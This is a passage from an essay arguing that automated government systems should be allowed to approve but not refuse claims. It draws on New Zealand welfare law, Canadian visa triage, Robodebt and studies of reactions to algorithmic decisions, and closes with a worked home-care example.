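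The Salvation Army told MPs in 2025 that automated systems can't account for the addictions, mental illness or unstable housing of many people it helps. The Law Society objected that some sanctions require judgement and that the ministry's standard was too weak a safeguard. The Otago Daily Times article *AI will help moderinse welfare system, Govt believes* reports that during the debate on the 2026 law, the Labour MP Helen White complained that officials had blacked out the part of the impact statement explaining what problem the law would solve. The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the added safeguards but remained concerned about how broad the power was.

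The public service union warned that the ministry was losing the experienced staff who would notice mistakes. Waatea News mentions reports that the ministry had wrongly suspended some people's payments after a law change, but it doesn't say automation caused this.

The Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, revised in 2026, still does not ban automated refusals. Ministers have promised to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, but the standard lets the ministry automate discretionary ones if the responsible manager accepts any remaining legal risk. Unlike the earlier version, it gives people who review a challenged decision the power to look beyond the automated part.

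### Why treat the two answers differently

The main argument for the rule is that wrongful refusals usually do more harm than wrongful approvals. The rule also means that the system's unreviewed mistakes are wrongful approvals, which an auditor can find in the agency's records a year later, whereas wrongful refusals tend to stay hidden.

If the system wrongly approves someone, the agency has to correct the mistake, and it has staff and records to do so. A client who is wrongly refused has to find the right form, understand the reason and gather evidence while going without the service. When the system can approve but not refuse, a person can ask the client for a missing document before she loses anything.

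The rule also slows down mass refusals. Without it, a faulty update could make a system reject 10,000 clients overnight, and they might all miss the rent before anyone found the fault. If each refusal needs 20 minutes of an official's time, 10,000 refusals would take more than 3,300 hours, and somebody would probably notice the pattern well before the end. A government that wanted to save money by refusing more people would also need an official's time for each refusal. It could still change the eligibility rules, but it would have to do so openly.

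None of these arguments depends on the model being less accurate than a person. They would be weaker for a service where a wrongful approval can't be undone, such as a licence to drive a bus.

### Waiting and suspicion

Clients whom the system doesn't approve have to wait for a person to review their application. Das and colleagues also analysed Reddit discussions among people applying for Canadian visas. One applicant reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another wanted her parents with her for a baby due in November. The posts can't show whether the triage system lengthened these waits, and it may have shortened them by saving officers' time. But if the parents' visas didn't arrive until January, the delay would do much the same harm as a refusal, because they would miss the birth.

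Referral may also make an official suspicious. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants qualify and the system approves 60 of those 90. The officials then see the other 40 applicants, of whom 30 qualify and 10 don't, so a quarter of the people they assess are ineligible, compared with a tenth of all applicants. An official who knows this may reasonably be more doubtful from the start. But if she marks an applicant down for low savings and then again for having been referred, she may be counting the savings twice, because they may be the reason for the referral.

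Canada doesn't tell officers the system's rules or show them its analysis. This helps, but an officer who has to decide eligibility can presumably tell that the system hasn't already approved it. An agency could hide this better by also sending officers a random 5% of the cases it could have approved automatically, through the same queue. Those clients would wait longer, but the agency would learn how often its officers refuse people who plainly qualify.

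The rule can increase wrongful refusals if the system approves too few applicants. Suppose a fully automatic system would approve 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuse 300, of whom 40 are entitled. If the agency refers only those 300 to officials, the officials can't add any refusals, and if they catch half of the mistakes, wrongful refusals fall from 40 to 20. But a cautious agency might automatically approve only the 400 safest cases and refer 600. The fully automatic system would have approved the extra 300 applicants, and 280 of them might be entitled. If officials wrongly refuse one in ten of those 280, that adds 28 wrongful refusals, for a total of 48. An agency that adopts the rule to protect clients should therefore let the system approve generously.

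A deadline can limit the wait. If no official has decided after 30 days, for example, the system could grant the service, since the rule lets it approve. That would be reasonable for a modest benefit but not for a visa or a risky operation.

If reviewers confirm every refusal, as Cigna's doctors seem to have done, the rule becomes a formality. Hiding the model's result makes it harder for officials to copy, but they can also refuse people by template. Canadian immigration lawyers have complained of generic refusals by officers using Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that condenses visa files. One Reddit user said Canada refused a friend for insufficient funds, although the friend reported having C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. Nobody can check this account, but it illustrates that a refusal can be baffling even when a person makes it. The official should have to name the fact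 that counts against the client and let her answer before the refusal takes effect.

### Approvals that become debts

An automatic approval can harm the client later. Suppose a system grants a man $60 a week towards his rent, using an old figure that an official would have questioned. Nobody notices the error for 40 weeks, and he then has to repay $2,400 that he has already spent on rent. He might have preferred to wait a week for the right answer.

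The agency could prevent this by bearing the loss itself when the client gave honest information and the system made the mistake. It would then probably approve fewer people automatically, so more people would wait. For a small weekly payment, that trade-off seems fair.

The rule should also cover demands for repayment, because they take away something the client has already received. Otherwise an agency could let a system approve everyone and later demand the money back. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked much like this, using an automated calculation to demand repayment of benefits that clients had received years earlier.

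### One undisputed fact

Some refusals need no judgement. If a woman of 40 applies for a pension that starts at 65, having an official read her file only makes her wait longer for the same answer. A sensible exception would let the system refuse her if her age rules out the pension whatever else is true, and if she has confirmed her age knowing the consequence. The application form could tell her that the pension starts at 65 and ask whether 1986 is her correct year of birth. The system can close the application if she confirms the year, but a person takes over if she corrects it or doesn't answer.

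This exception would not have covered the South African woman whose sister sent her R700 for medicine, because she would have agreed that the money reached her account but not that it was income.

New Zealand's automatic suspensions also rest on a single fact, that no certificate or reply has arrived. The client may not dispute that fact, but it doesn't show that she has recovered or that her income has changed. She may be too ill to open her post. In its impact statement, the ministry acknowledged that some disabled people may find it hard to respond in time. The 2026 bill allows extensions of up to 40 working days for a good reason and defers the requirement for many people in hospital or residential care. Most other clients have to ask for more time before the deadline, which someone who never saw the letter can't do.

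Before suspending a payment, the ministry could have an official phone the client who failed to reply. At 15 minutes a call, phoning 10,000 clients would take 2,500 hours of staff time. If the official couldn't reach a client, she could suspend the payment herself, since an agency can't keep paying people indefinitely without knowing whether they qualify.

### How people react to automated refusals

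One possible defence of the rule is that people resent a machine's refusal more than a person's. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies comparing how consumers responded to favourable and unfavourable decisions, for example on loan applications, when either an algorithm or a person made them.

Participants reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did. The difference was smaller for rejections. According to the researchers, applicants can easily take a loan officer's acceptance as recognition of their own merits, but find this harder when an algorithm accepts them. The researchers add that rejected applicants tend to blame something other than themselves, whoever made the decision.

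This result suggests that an agency that only wanted clients to like it should do the opposite of the rule, using people for approvals and machines for refusals. But clients' reactions don't show whether a refusal was right or what harm it did. A wrongly refused woman might feel better after a kind conversation with an official and still be unable to pay her rent. The studies also looked at how consumers react to companies, which may be a poor guide to how someone feels when the state stops the money she lives on.

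Reactions do matter in other ways. The distress a decision causes is a harm, and if people stop applying because they expect a machine to reject them, the agency will miss clients who are entitled to help. A complaint can also contain a good argument, even if few clients share it. If a client is angry because nobody asked for her side of the story, the agency should consider whether it ought to have asked.

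### Four hours when she needs nine

The rule is hardest to apply in cases like Mrs Pardoe's application for home care. The model has granted her level 3, but the nurse thinks she needs level 5. An agency could call this an approval, so the effect of the rule depends on what counts as a refusal.

| What counts as a refusal | What the system may do with the level-3 result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Getting nothing | Grant level 3 and close the case | The agency could put every client on level 1 and say that it had refused nobody. |
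| Anything below level 8 | Refer her to a person | Nearly every client waits, including those who want only an hour or two of help. |
| Less than the need that she, or someone who knows her case, has put forward | Start level 3 at once and refer the other five hours to a person | The result depends on whether somebody puts forward the right level. |

The last version is the best of the three, and uses the standard already adopted for smaller grants. Mrs Pardoe gets four hours of help from Monday, and a person with the power to grant level 5 decides about the rest after reading the nurse's comments on the pans and the pills. If the model had returned level 5 or higher, she could have had the full amount straight away.

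To make this work, the agency should have the nurse record the level she considers appropriate before she sees the model's result. Otherwise she might adjust her level to match the model's. She should do this for every client, including those who ask for nothing in particular.

The review of the missing hours should not put the first four hours at risk. If it could also lower Mrs Pardoe's level, she might decide that she was managing well enough and tell the agency not to bother. A safeguard that New Zealand introduced for child-support payments is a useful precedent. A report released with the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2025) explains that staff may replace an automated decision with one more favourable to the client.

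Suppose Mrs Pardoe gets her nine hours and the agency reassesses her a year later. She tells the new assessor that she is fine, and the model returns level 3 again. This result would now cut her help, so the system may not apply it. She keeps all nine hours until a person has looked at her case. If that takes six weeks and the model was right, the agency will have paid for 30 hours she didn't need, but if the model was wrong, she will have kept help she needed during those weeks.
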